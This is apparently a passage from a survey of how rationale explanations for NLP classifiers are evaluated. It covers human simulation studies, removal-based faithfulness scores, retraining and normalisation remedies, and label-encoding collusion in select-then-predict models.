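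*Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) questions the common preference for short rationales by having readers guess labels from the highlighted text alone. The researchers built LimitedInk, a select-then-predict model that can highlight any chosen share of a text, and took 100 film reviews that it had classified correctly. For each review, they prepared rationales covering 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of the words, along with random selections of the same lengths. They replaced the hidden words with ellipses of random length, and no participant saw the same review twice. 110 people completed 1,169 sets of five reviews.

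With 10 percent of the words, readers guessed correctly 61 percent of the time from LimitedInk's rationales and 63 percent from random words. The rationales were clearly no better than random words, though the gap is too small to show that they were worse. Longer rationales did help. With 40 percent of the words, F1 for negative reviews was 0.80 with LimitedInk and 0.70 with random words, and for positive reviews 0.81 and 0.71. The benefit of adding more text started to level off at about 40 percent, whereas most earlier work on these reviews had selected 10 to 30 percent.

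Length may not be the only factor. Readers in the study by Jain and colleagues did well with continuous passages covering only 30 percent of each review, even when the passages were chosen at random. Such passages are easier to follow than scattered words.

Agreement with annotators was a poor measure of how much LimitedInk's rationales helped readers. The version that marked half the text had a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 0.26 against the human rationales. Marking a random half of the words would also give a recall of about 0.50, though BERT's length limit may have lowered the model's score. Readers still classified reviews better from LimitedInk's half than from a random half, with an F1 of 0.78 compared with 0.70 for negative reviews.

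Length also complicates comparisons between different kinds of explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares six kinds, including lists of important words and step-by-step reasoning, for language models that answer questions. For one model, the average length ranges from 10 to 45 words, depending on the kind. If readers do better with longer explanations, the extra text may be part of the reason.

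### Agreement as a goal, or as imitation

Whether agreement with human rationales is worth pursuing for its own sake depends partly on what the rationale is for. A medical coder or fact-checker who needs to find evidence quickly benefits from a highlight on the passage a colleague would have chosen, however the classifier used it. Brinner and Zarrieß likewise consider similarity to human rationales potentially desirable, even when the rationale doesn't perfectly match the network's reasoning. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, treat plausibility as a secondary aim because their main concern is which words the predictor could use.

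A model can raise its agreement score by copying the form of human marks. For example, without the term that favors continuous passages, MaRC's IOU F1 falls from 0.163 to 0.091, but its comprehensiveness rises slightly, from 0.518 to 0.535. The term makes the highlights look much more like a person's without making them a better account of what the classifier depends on. Carton, Rathore and Tan also point out that human rationales do not necessarily do well on removal tests themselves, which contradicts their use as a gold standard.

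Agreement with human rationales is more informative when the method was not trained on them. MaRC gets its rationales from a classifier trained only on labels, so a strong match would be some evidence that the classifier relies on the same words as people. A multi-task model learns to reproduce human rationales, so a strong match may show only that this training worked.

A poor match is harder to interpret, because the explanation method, the annotators or the classifier may be at fault. In product reviews, for example, the word "problems" can indicate a positive label, perhaps because satisfied customers write that they had none. If the classifier used that word, a method that highlighted it would be correct, but the highlight would puzzle readers and might lower the method's agreement score.

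## Testing whether the rationale drives the label

The two removal scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, don't depend on human marks, but they require a definite set of tokens to remove or keep. Attention, gradients and LIME give every token a score, and any single cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, so DeYoung and colleagues use five. For comprehensiveness, they delete the top-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens in turn and average the drops in probability. For sufficiency, they keep those tokens and delete the others.

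If the five deletions lower the probability of "positive" by 0.02, 0.06, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.40, the average comprehensiveness is 0.16. Researchers call this kind of average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The curve shows the probability falling as more tokens are deleted, and the average drop corresponds to the area between the curve and the original probability.

The same percentages remove very different numbers of tokens from long and short texts. In a film review of average length, the five steps remove about 8, 39, 77, 155 and 387 tokens. In a typical e-SNLI example, with 16 tokens, 1 percent and 5 percent are both less than one token.

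### Four rankings of the same tokens

DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier per dataset and ranked the tokens in four ways, so any difference within a row of the table comes from the ranking. Each cell gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), then sufficiency (lower is better). Scores for the random ranking are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
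|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
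| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME has the best scores on every dataset except Evidence Inference, where the classifier was poor and no ranking made much difference. On FEVER, attention is hardly better than chance. On e-SNLI, the tokens with the most attention preserve the prediction less well than random tokens do.

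LIME has an advantage on removal tests because it also hides tokens and records how the output changes. Some critics argue that a removal score is itself an attribution method, so a good result may show only that the two methods are similar.

Trial and error can also produce good scores. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, tried random sets of tokens and kept whichever scored best. With the same amount of computation, usually 1,000 runs of the model per explanation, this beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A more systematic search did better still. Searching for high scores is a sensible way to find rationales if the scores measure faithfulness well, but otherwise it can find text that scores well only because the measure is flawed.

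### Text with holes in it

A film review with half its words deleted one by one is unlike anything the classifier was trained on. If the classifier's confidence falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar text.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that an image classifier can fail on altered images mainly because they are unfamiliar. When they replaced a random 90 percent of each image's pixels with a uniform value, the accuracy of a network trained on intact images fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. But a new network trained on the altered images reached 63.53 percent, so most of the useful information was still there.

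Hase and colleagues consider this argument incomplete. Removing the tokens clearly caused the change in a particular trained network's output, but people expect an importance score to reflect what the network learned from its training data. On inputs unlike that data, the output depends heavily on other things, such as the network's random starting values.

They illustrate this with a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. To test a word's importance, the experimenter replaces it with a mask symbol, which never occurred in the sentiment training. Suppose the classifier gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive and happens to give the mask symbol 0.50. The importance of "superb" is then 0.45. After another training run, the mask symbol might get 0.80, and the importance would be only 0.15, although both classifiers learned the same thing about "superb".

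Two papers can also report different scores for the same rationale because they removed its tokens in different ways. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and compared the accuracy that remained. Replacing tokens with a mask symbol, or blocking the network's attention to them, lowered accuracy the least. Cutting them out of the text, as DeYoung and colleagues do, lowered it by up to 4.7 percentage points more with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Setting the token vectors to zero lowered it by up to 10.5 points more with BERT.

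Another option is to remove only part of each token. In *EvalxNLP*, a software toolkit for comparing post-hoc methods, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) use "soft" versions of both scores, which randomly drop some of the numbers in each token's vector depending on the token's importance. They cite evidence that this measures faithfulness more accurately than removing whole tokens. But partly erased vectors are still unlike those the network was trained on, so this probably reduces the problem without solving it.

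### Retraining on what is left

Hooker and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Rank the features of every training and test example by their importance to the original network.
2. Replace the top share, such as 30 percent, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training data.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test data, and compare it with the accuracy after random removal.

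If a ranking finds the important features, a new network trained on examples with those features removed should do badly. Unfamiliar input would not explain the poor results, because the network has trained on examples damaged in the same way. In tests on three large image collections, several widely used gradient methods did no better than a random ranking.

To check the procedure, the researchers made artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label. They then removed the features according to the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, wrongly suggesting that the ranking was good, but when they retrained the model, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 useless features were gone.

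ROAR tests a retrained network instead of the original, and the retrained network may learn from features that the original ignored. ROAR also scores a ranking method over a whole dataset, so it cannot show whether the highlight on a particular review is faithful.

A good ROAR score can even come from a ranking that contains no information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with a small example. Suppose the data have two yes-or-no features, and the label is always equal to the first. Some networks rely on the first feature and others on the second, and an accurate importance map identifies which one a given network uses. Replacing that map with one that always points to the first feature gives the best possible ROAR score, because a network retrained without that feature can only guess the label. The replacement gets this score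 even though it is the same for every network.

Song and colleagues found a similar effect with real images. Blurring an importance map cannot add information about the network, but one type of blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. Blurred maps lead to the removal of solid patches, which destroys more of an image's content than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, erasing a random rectangle covering half of each image reduced accuracy to 28 percent, compared with 71 percent for erasing half the pixels at random. They did not test text, but a ranking that favors whole phrases might benefit in the same way, since a missing word can often be guessed from its neighbors.

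### Training on masked text

Hase and colleagues suggest preparing the classifier for the test during training. For every training example, they add a copy that keeps the label but hides a random 50 to 95 percent of the tokens. The classifier then uses the same parameters for full and masked text, so an experimenter can test individual rationales without training a second network.

Accuracy on normal text fell by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets. Accuracy on texts with randomly removed tokens rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the different ways of removing tokens now gave nearly the same results.

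The removal scores changed a great deal. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of the best rationale found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 percentage points, and LIME's fell from 52.0 to 36.3. Hase and colleagues explain that a network's confidence is easier to push toward 0 or 1 with text it hasn't learned to handle. Part of the ordinary classifier's apparent faithfulness was therefore probably a reaction to unfamiliar input.

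Training on masked text also changed which method scored better. On SNLI, the dataset behind e-SNLI, a search method called Anchors had a better sufficiency score than LIME for the ordinary classifier, 11.9 against 20.0. For the classifier trained on masked text, LIME had the better score, 27.1 against 31.0.

This seems the most practical remedy for a developer who is still building a classifier. It doesn't help with one already in use, because retraining it on masked text produces a different classifier, which may rely on different words. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that the random starting values may still have some influence.

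### When two words say the same thing

Redundant evidence causes a different problem, even in a classifier that handles incomplete text perfectly. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 if a review contains "superb", "enjoyed" or both, and 0.50 otherwise.

| Text | Probability of "positive" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.90 | – |
| Without "superb" | 0.90 | 0 |
| Without "enjoyed" | 0.90 | 0 |
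| Without either word | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A rationale that consists only of "superb" has a sufficiency of 0, which is ideal. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, which suggests that the word had no influence, even though the classifier does use it. A method that deletes one word at a time would rank both words at the bottom, along with words the classifier ignores. No pair of importance scores can match all the deletions, because each word needs a score of 0 to match its own row, but the two scores must add up to 0.40 to match the last row.

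A large drop in probability is thus some evidence that the deleted words mattered, but a small drop is poor evidence that they did not. In Carton and colleagues' 2020 study of human rationales, an annotator marked one insult in a Wikipedia comment but missed a second. Deleting the marked insult lowered the probability of "personal attack" by only 0.001.

Retraining does not help either. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If "great" is hidden throughout the data, a retrained classifier can learn to use "liked" instead, and accuracy hardly falls. Their solution, Recursive ROAR, hides the top-ranked tenth of the tokens, trains a new classifier, recalculates importance from it, and repeats. Once "great" is hidden, a faithful method should rank "liked" near the top, so the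 next round hides that too.

With this procedure, Madsen and colleagues compared attention, gradients, input times gradient and integrated gradients on eight datasets. No method was consistently the most faithful, and the results depended on both the task and the type of network. Integrated gradients required about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients, and its results rarely justified the difference. On the diabetes records that Jain and Wallace had used, in which doctors often repeat themselves, gradients were faithful only when the researchers recalculated importance after each round. Each round involves a different classifier, however, so the procedure moves further from the classifier it was meant to explain.

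Carton and colleagues offer a way to detect redundancy without retraining. They delete more and more random words from a rationale and plot its sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If the rationale contains several words that would each be enough to support the label, losing a few hardly affects sufficiency. Comprehensiveness falls quickly, however, because each deleted word moves back into the remaining text and can support the label there. Human rationales for film reviews and personal attacks showed this pattern. In e-SNLI, sufficiency fell quickly and comprehensiveness slowly, as one would expect when words are informative only in combination, such as a word from each sentence.

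### The same score for different classifiers

A drop of 0.30 is large for a classifier that starts at 0.90 and gives an empty text 0.50. It is less impressive if the empty text gets 0.10. Carton and colleagues therefore measure the drop that results from deleting everything:

n = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | empty text)

With comprehensiveness and sufficiency defined as drops in probability, their normalised scores are equivalent to

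normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / n

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / n

They limit both results to the range from 0 to 1, and a higher score is better for both. The running example had a comprehensiveness of 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0.05. If the classifier gives the empty text 0.50, n is 0.40 and the normalised scores are 0.75 and 0.88. If it gives the empty text 0.30, n is 0.60 and the normalised scores are 0.50 and 0.92.

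Normalisation shows which scores come from a classifier's default answer. Carton and colleagues' RoBERTa model labelled Wikipedia comments "no attack" unless it detected signs of an attack. When annotators marked nothing in a friendly comment, the empty rationale scored as almost perfectly sufficient, because the model gave an empty text the same label. After normalisation, the rationales for this class were barely better than empty ones. On FEVER, rationales for refuted claims had seemed more comprehensive than those for supported claims, and normalisation removed most of the difference. On Movie Reviews and MultiRC, a gap between the classes remained, so the default answer did not fully explain the difference there.

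When n is close to zero, the formulas divide by a tiny number, so the results mean little. Normalisation also cannot remove variation that arises during training. The accuracy of Carton and colleagues' models settled after one pass through the training data, but the normalised scores sometimes kept changing considerably. Two versions of a model with equal accuracy can therefore give the same rationale different scores.

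An empty text is only one reference point, and classifiers also differ in how they combine words. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two simple classifiers that each add up contributions from four words. In the first, the words contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the second, they contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Deleting the words one by one in the correct order gives total drops of

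0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, with an average of 0.75, for the first classifier

0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, with an average of 0.90, for the second.

Both rankings are perfectly faithful, but the second gets a higher score because that classifier relies mostly on one word. Redundancy affects the score even more. In another of their examples, the best possible average is 0.60 if one word from a pair is enough, and 0.925 if the classifier needs both words, so that deleting either removes the pair's whole contribution.

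Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest averages that any order of deletion can produce for a given classifier and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both perfect rankings then score 1. The limits differ just as much for real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible average was around 0.3 for one sentiment model and around 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but quite poor for the second.

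Finding the exact limits is feasible only for very short texts, since even 12 tokens have 479 million possible orders. A faster search keeps only the most promising orders at each step. This search took about ten minutes on a powerful processor for a text of 512 tokens. It had to keep many more orders at each step for models trained on AG News than for the other models.

The correction often changed which classifier seemed to have the most faithful explanations. It had less effect on which explanation method scored best for a single classifier. ERASER's comparisons within each dataset are therefore safer than comparisons between classifiers, such as those between ExPred's scores and other models' scores. Edin and colleagues found eleven papers at leading conferences that compared different classifiers without normalising. However, the normalisation method still measures the effect of deleting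 tokens, so unfamiliar text can distort the limits as well as the score.

### How human rationales fare

Human rationales, the evidence people mark for a label, often scored poorly on removal tests when Carton and colleagues tried them with six datasets and four kinds of classifier. Even for RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier, average comprehensiveness was only between 0.3 and 0.5. In five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees.

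The annotators' intentions did not predict the scores well either. The rationales in Movie Reviews had the second-highest comprehensiveness for RoBERTa, although the annotators had not tried to mark all the evidence.

A low score can have several causes. Some rationales omit necessary words, such as the album title in the FEVER claim about *No Way Out*. In other cases, the annotator seems to have marked the right words, but the classifier doesn't use them as a person would. In one e-SNLI example, one sentence describes a man sitting on a couch and the other describes a man "laying down" on it. Given only the words the annotator had marked, the model gave its original label almost no probability, even though the difference in posture makes the sentences contradictory.

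Lower confidence also does not always mean worse predictions. On MultiRC, RoBERTa was less confident on average when it received only the human rationale, but it was right more often. Training on rationales alone improved accuracy on rationale-only text for four of the six datasets. The improvement was clearest for e-SNLI, so part of the original problem there must have been that the input was unfamiliar.

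### What a sufficiency score responds to

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, question whether sufficiency measures the quality of a rationale at all. The score compares the full text with the rationale, so it also depends on the words outside the rationale. In the running example, removing the complaint "The plot drags" might make the classifier more confident in "positive". Sufficiency would then be negative, even though the three marked words were no more informative than before.

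Kamp and colleagues therefore prefer to call the score "contextual impact", meaning the influence of the text outside the rationale. A score near zero means that this text has little net effect on the prediction.

Researchers tested whether sufficient human rationales are also useful for training, using four transformers of similar size and six datasets for tasks including sentiment classification, hate speech detection and finding arguments in text. If a low sufficiency score meant that a rationale was highly informative, models should easily learn to find such rationales and benefit from training their attention on them. Sufficiency was unrelated to how well a model learned to find the rationales. For BERT, lower scores went with larger benefits from attention training (a correlation of −0.49), but six datasets are too few to rule out chance.

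Contrary to expectations, models were often more accurate on the individual texts with the highest scores, where the context had the most impact. For a BERT model trained with the help of human rationales to find arguments on unfamiliar topics, accuracy differed by 62 percentage points between the top and bottom tenth of texts. For ModernBERT, a newer model, accuracy hardly differed.

The formula may explain some of this. Kamp and colleagues use the probability of the correct label in their illustration. If a model mislabels a text, that probability is already low and can't fall much, so large drops occur mainly among texts the model gets right. Their broader point doesn't depend on this result. Sufficiency is hard to interpret on its own, but it can help to compare two rationales for the same text and classifier, since the probability for the full text is the same for both.

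### Testing the tests

Researchers cannot directly observe the real reason for a prediction, so all these scores are substitutes for it. One way to check a score is to create a case in which the answer is known. In 2022, Chun Sik Chan and colleagues proposed a simple version, in which a metric scores pairs of attributions, one real and one random. They called the share of pairs in which the real one scores better the metric's diagnosticity.

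Random text makes no sense as a written explanation, so Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create more realistic pairs by changing what a language model takes to be true. In one version of the model, Rihanna is a researcher, and in another she is a lawyer. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. If u is the faithful explanation and v the unfaithful one, a metric F has a diagnosticity of

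D(F) = share of pairs for which F(u) > F(v).

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics for scoring written explanations on four tasks and two language models, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2. No metric was significantly better on every task and model than random scoring, which would be right half the time. The most reliable metric, which rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether its answer stays the same, was significantly better than random in five of the eight combinations of task and model. Another metric, which replaces the reasoning with dots, scored 0.824 for Qwen on fact-checking but 0.280 for Gemma on the same task.

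Two of the metrics scored close to zero, but this doesn't mean they preferred the wrong explanation. They give only a few possible values, so they often rate both explanations equally, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. The edits also did not always work. On the analogy task, the edited model assigned the higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation in fewer than half of the cases, so the "known" answers there may be wrong.

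These experiments show that a metric can seem reasonable and still fail on cases with a known answer. They concern written explanations, so they do not show that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are equally unreliable. Bastings and colleagues ran a comparable test for highlighted words, planting artificial shortcuts in real training data and checking whether attribution methods found them. Madsen and colleagues consider this the most valid of the earlier approaches, but caution that a method that finds a planted shortcut might still do badly on ordinary text, where the classifier works differently.

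### Select-then-predict models

DeYoung and colleagues reasonably report no removal scores for select-then-predict models. Suppose such a model selects "but superb enjoyed" from the running example, and its predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.90. Running the predictor on the rationale alone repeats the original calculation, so the probability stays at 0.90 and sufficiency is 0. That is the ideal score, but it is uninformative because any selection of words would produce it.

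Comprehensiveness has the opposite problem. If the experimenter deletes the three words and reruns the whole model, the selector will choose something else, perhaps "every minute", and the predictor might return 0.85. That drop of 0.05 would make the original rationale seem unimportant, even though the predictor received only those three words in the first run. If the experimenter instead skips the selector and gives the predictor all the remaining words, the predictor receives a kind of text it has never trained on.

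More useful tests examine the two networks separately. An experimenter can keep the mask fixed and replace the selected words one at a time to find out which of them the predictor used. To find out how the rest of the review affects the label, the experimenter can change "drags" to "flies", run the selector again, and check whether the selection and the label change. The second test matters because, as Hase and colleagues point out, a reader will misunderstand a rationale that the model selected after it had, in effect, already determined the label.

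## How the choice of words can carry the label

In collusion, the selector determines the label and encodes it in tokens whose meaning is irrelevant. Suppose the selector keeps only a full stop when a film review is positive and only a comma when it is negative, and the predictor has learned to map a full stop to "positive" and a comma to "negative". The running example is positive and contains one of each, so its rationale would be just the final full stop. If the selector always determines the label correctly, accuracy is perfect, but the rationales don't explain why a review was classified as positive or negative.

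Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) described such codes in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* and called the problem degeneration. A selector could also encode the label without punctuation, for example by keeping the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. Any selector that can classify the text by itself could do this.

A choice between two tokens conveys one bit of information, enough for a label with two possible values. Longer rationales can convey much more. There are 455 ways to choose three of the fifteen tokens in the running example, so the choice could convey almost nine bits (log₂ 455 ≈ 8.8) if the predictor can tell which positions the selector chose.

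The usual penalties for long or scattered rationales don't prevent such codes. With the weights used earlier for Lei and colleagues' loss function, selecting "but", "superb" and "enjoyed" adds 0.0045 to the loss. Selecting just the comma adds 0.0015, and selecting just the final full stop adds 0.0009.

The guarantee about excluded words still holds, since the predictor receives only the full stop. But if someone replaces "superb" and "enjoyed" with "dreadful" and "hated" and reruns the selector, it will choose the comma, and the label will become negative. The excluded words therefore determine the label through the selector's choice of token.

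### How a meaningless token becomes a signal

Such a code can develop without anyone intending it. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to sampling bias. The predictor learns from the tokens a particular selector picks, and a token unrelated to the label in the full texts may be related to it among the selected tokens.

For example, take 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, each with a full stop and a comma. Knowing that a review contains a full stop says nothing about its label. Now suppose that an untrained selector happens to keep the full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones, and the comma in the others. Then

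P(positive | the review contains a full stop) = 0.50

P(positive | the selector kept the full stop) = 60 / (60 + 40) = 0.60.

The predictor learns to give "positive" a probability of 0.60 when it receives a full stop and 0.40 when it receives a comma. For a positive review, the loss is now 0.51 with the full stop and 0.92 with the comma, so training pushes the selector toward the full stop. For negative reviews, it pushes the selector toward the comma. This strengthens the correlation between punctuation and label, which makes the predictor more confident, which in turn strengthens the correlation further.

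To show how easily a predictor learns from meaningless selections, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep about 10 percent of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy, so its choices were essentially random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training reviews for aroma. A predictor trained on full reviews was right only about 58 percent of the time on the same fragments, where guessing would give 50. They conclude that the fragments contained very little sentiment and that the predictor trained on them had learned irrelevant patterns.

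The 58 percent may be somewhat too low, because the predictor was trained on full reviews rather than fragments. But the first predictor also did poorly on validation reviews. This supports the researchers' conclusion, because if the fragments had expressed clear opinions, what the first predictor learned from them should have worked on new reviews too.

This experiment shows only how such a code begins to form. The selector was not rewarded for conveying the label, so the predictor could do little more than fit accidental patterns in the training data. Once a selector has learned to convey the label, it can also do so for new reviews, so good validation accuracy no longer rules out the problem.

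### Signs of collusion in trained models

Yu and colleagues tested whether the selector in the 2016 design used its choice of words as a code for the label. They trained the design to classify descriptions of a beer's appearance, with penalties for selecting more than 20 percent of the words or more than three separate pieces. The selector tended to pick colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Since most of these descriptions begin with the colour, it could use some colours to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. Accuracy on the development set was 76.4 percent, compared with 82.3 percent for a model that read the full text. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the code did not generalize well.

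This is suggestive but not conclusive. Drinkers may really prefer some colours. If they do, a colour word is weak but valid evidence, and a model that relied on it would also lose accuracy.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled test in *FR*. They started with a selector that used a code, then checked whether ordinary training would correct it. Using beer reviews labelled for palate, they first trained the selector alone to select a review's first token only if the review belonged to one of the two classes. They stopped this training at various levels of accuracy, added an untrained predictor, and trained both networks together as usual. The table compares the standard 2016 design with FR, a model whose selector and predictor share an encoder.

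| How well the first token initially signalled the label | Standard model: label accuracy | Standard model: token F1 | FR: label accuracy | FR: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deliberate code | 90.0% | 65.5 | 89.7% | 67.0 |
| 62–63% | 87.2% | 43.9 | 84.0% | 59.6 |
| 66–67% | 83.9% | 42.7 | 81.5% | 63.4 |
| 71% | 84.1% | 10.8 | 88.3% | 58.1 |
| 76% | 87.6% | 8.8 | 84.8% | 51.0 |

In the last row, the standard model labelled 87.6 percent of the test reviews correctly, but its rationales barely overlapped with the human ones. People marked about 12 percent of the text, so a random selection of the same length would have a token F1 of about 13, higher than the model's 8.8. A developer who compared only label accuracy would have preferred this model to FR. The test shows that joint training may fail to remove a code that has already formed. It does not show how often collusion happens, because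 models don't normally start with a code.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested models that had no deliberate code. They trained a separate network to predict a model's decision from the mask, without any of the words. The table shows how often the network was right.

| Dataset | Guessing | 2016 design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
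| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 50.0% | 59.7% | 52.2% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 50.0% | 69.1% | 54.2% |
| Elec (electronics reviews) | 50.0% | 60.8% | 58.4% |
| AG News (four topics) | 25.0% | 41.4% | 35.4% |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3% | 33.5% | 38.9% |

The masks often contained some information about the decision, usually more when the two networks had trained together. In another test, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict the decision from only the number of selected tokens and the counts of capital letters and a few punctuation marks. On IMDB, these counts predicted the 2016 design's decisions 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 51.2 percent when the counts came from the full reviews.

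They acknowledge that this does not prove the predictors used such signals. Honest rationales can also leave a pattern, for example if complaints tend to be longer than praise. But nothing in the design prevents a predictor from using the pattern.

### A third network for the leftover text

In the full-stop code, all the words that express an opinion remain outside the rationale. Yu and colleagues therefore added a third network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words. If L_p is the predictor's loss and L_c the third network's loss, the selector receives the additional penalty

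L_gap = max(L_p − L_c + h, 0),

where h is a margin. Suppose h is 0.5 and the selector keeps only the full stop of the running example. Both networks can identify the label, so both losses might be 0.1, and the penalty is 0.5. If the selector instead keeps "superb" and "enjoyed", and the third network's loss rises to 0.6 or more, the penalty disappears.

They tested this with the 2016 design and with an "introspective" selector, which also receives the label predicted by a full-text classifier. One task was to classify descriptions of a beer's appearance, and the other was to identify the relation between two terms in a sentence, with 19 possible answers. The beer rationales averaged eight words. For models without the third network, the researchers trained a separate network on the leftover text afterwards.

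| Model | Beer: accuracy from rationale | Beer: accuracy from leftover text | Relations: accuracy from rationale | Relations: accuracy from leftover text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% | 51.8% | 64.9% |
| 2016 design | 81.4% | 74.6% | 73.5% | 36.8% |
| 2016 design with third network | 82.9% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 30.9% |
| Introspective selector | 87.0% | 85.8% | 75.2% | 56.6% |
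| Introspective selector with third network | 85.3% | 73.6% | 76.2% | 29.1% |

The introspective selector's beer results are probably the clearest sign of collusion in these experiments. Its predictor was almost as accurate as a model that read the full text (87.1 percent). But removing its rationales left text that could still be classified with 85.8 percent accuracy, compared with 83.1 percent after removing random words. The selected words apparently contained little evidence of their own, so the predictor must have got the label largely from the way the selector chose them. With the third network, accuracy from the leftover text fell to 73.6 percent, and the model's own accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

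The third network makes the selector include the informative words, but the predictor can still ignore them. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Yiming Zheng and colleagues give a counterexample. An ordinary classifier reads the whole text and predicts the label. The selector then keeps the first word if the prediction is positive and the first two if it is negative, along with every informative word. This leaves nothing useful for the third network, but the predictor can still rely entirely on whether one or two opening words were kept. The additional words hide the problem by making the rationale look more reasonable.

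### Competing rationales for each label

In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) train selectors to compete, aiming to remove the advantage of encoding the label in the choice of words. For the label "positive", one selector works on positive reviews and a rival works on negative ones. Another network, the discriminator, receives a rationale and predicts whether it came from a positive review. The first selector learns to help the discriminator predict correctly, and the rival learns to mislead it. A second group of networks does the same for "negative".

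A full stop is useless to the first selector because the rival can find one in almost any negative review. "Superb" is more useful if it occurs in, say, 30 percent of positive reviews and 5 percent of negative ones. However often the first selector chooses it, the rival can choose it in at most 5 percent of negative reviews. The first selector therefore does best with words that are much more common in positive reviews than in negative ones.

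Chang and colleagues prove a version of this result and conclude that their method avoids degeneration. But the proof treats a text as an unordered collection of words that occur independently within each class, and assumes that the model also selects each word independently. It does not cover a code based on position, such as selecting the first word for one label and the last word for the other.

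On beer reviews, with about 10 percent of the text selected, the method had a higher token F1 than the 2016 design for appearance (59.9 vs. 56.2) and palate (50.9 vs. 47.5), but a lower one for aroma (40.1 vs. 57.3). The researchers suggest that human rationales for aroma often mix praise and criticism, while their method selects only one or the other and sometimes picks words about a different aspect.

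The method can also produce a rationale for the wrong label. For one positive beer review, it selected a phrase about the foam's "excellent retention" to support "positive" and "really light body like water" to support "negative". Both phrases are real evidence, so a reader who saw only one would learn that the review contains a reason for that label, but not how the model weighed the two phrases.

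### A shared encoder, a fixed judge and an attacker

FR, the model in the table above, uses one encoder for both jobs. The encoder first reads the full text, and a small output layer selects the rationale. The same encoder then reads the rationale alone, and another small layer predicts the label. The predictor receives only the selected words, so the guarantee about excluded words still holds.

The 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues gives a practical reason for this design. In the 2016 design, the predictor learns faster than the selector and adapts to poor selections before the selector has improved. The rationales were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's. A shared encoder makes both networks learn at the same speed. Because it also processes full texts, it should learn that full stops are unrelated to the verdict.

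The researchers prove that a perfectly trained model's predictor gives the same output for any two rationales containing only uninformative tokens, so a punctuation code cannot work. They acknowledge that real models don't meet this ideal. In the experiment with the deliberate code, FR's token F1 still fell from 67.0 to 51.0, though far less than the standard model's.

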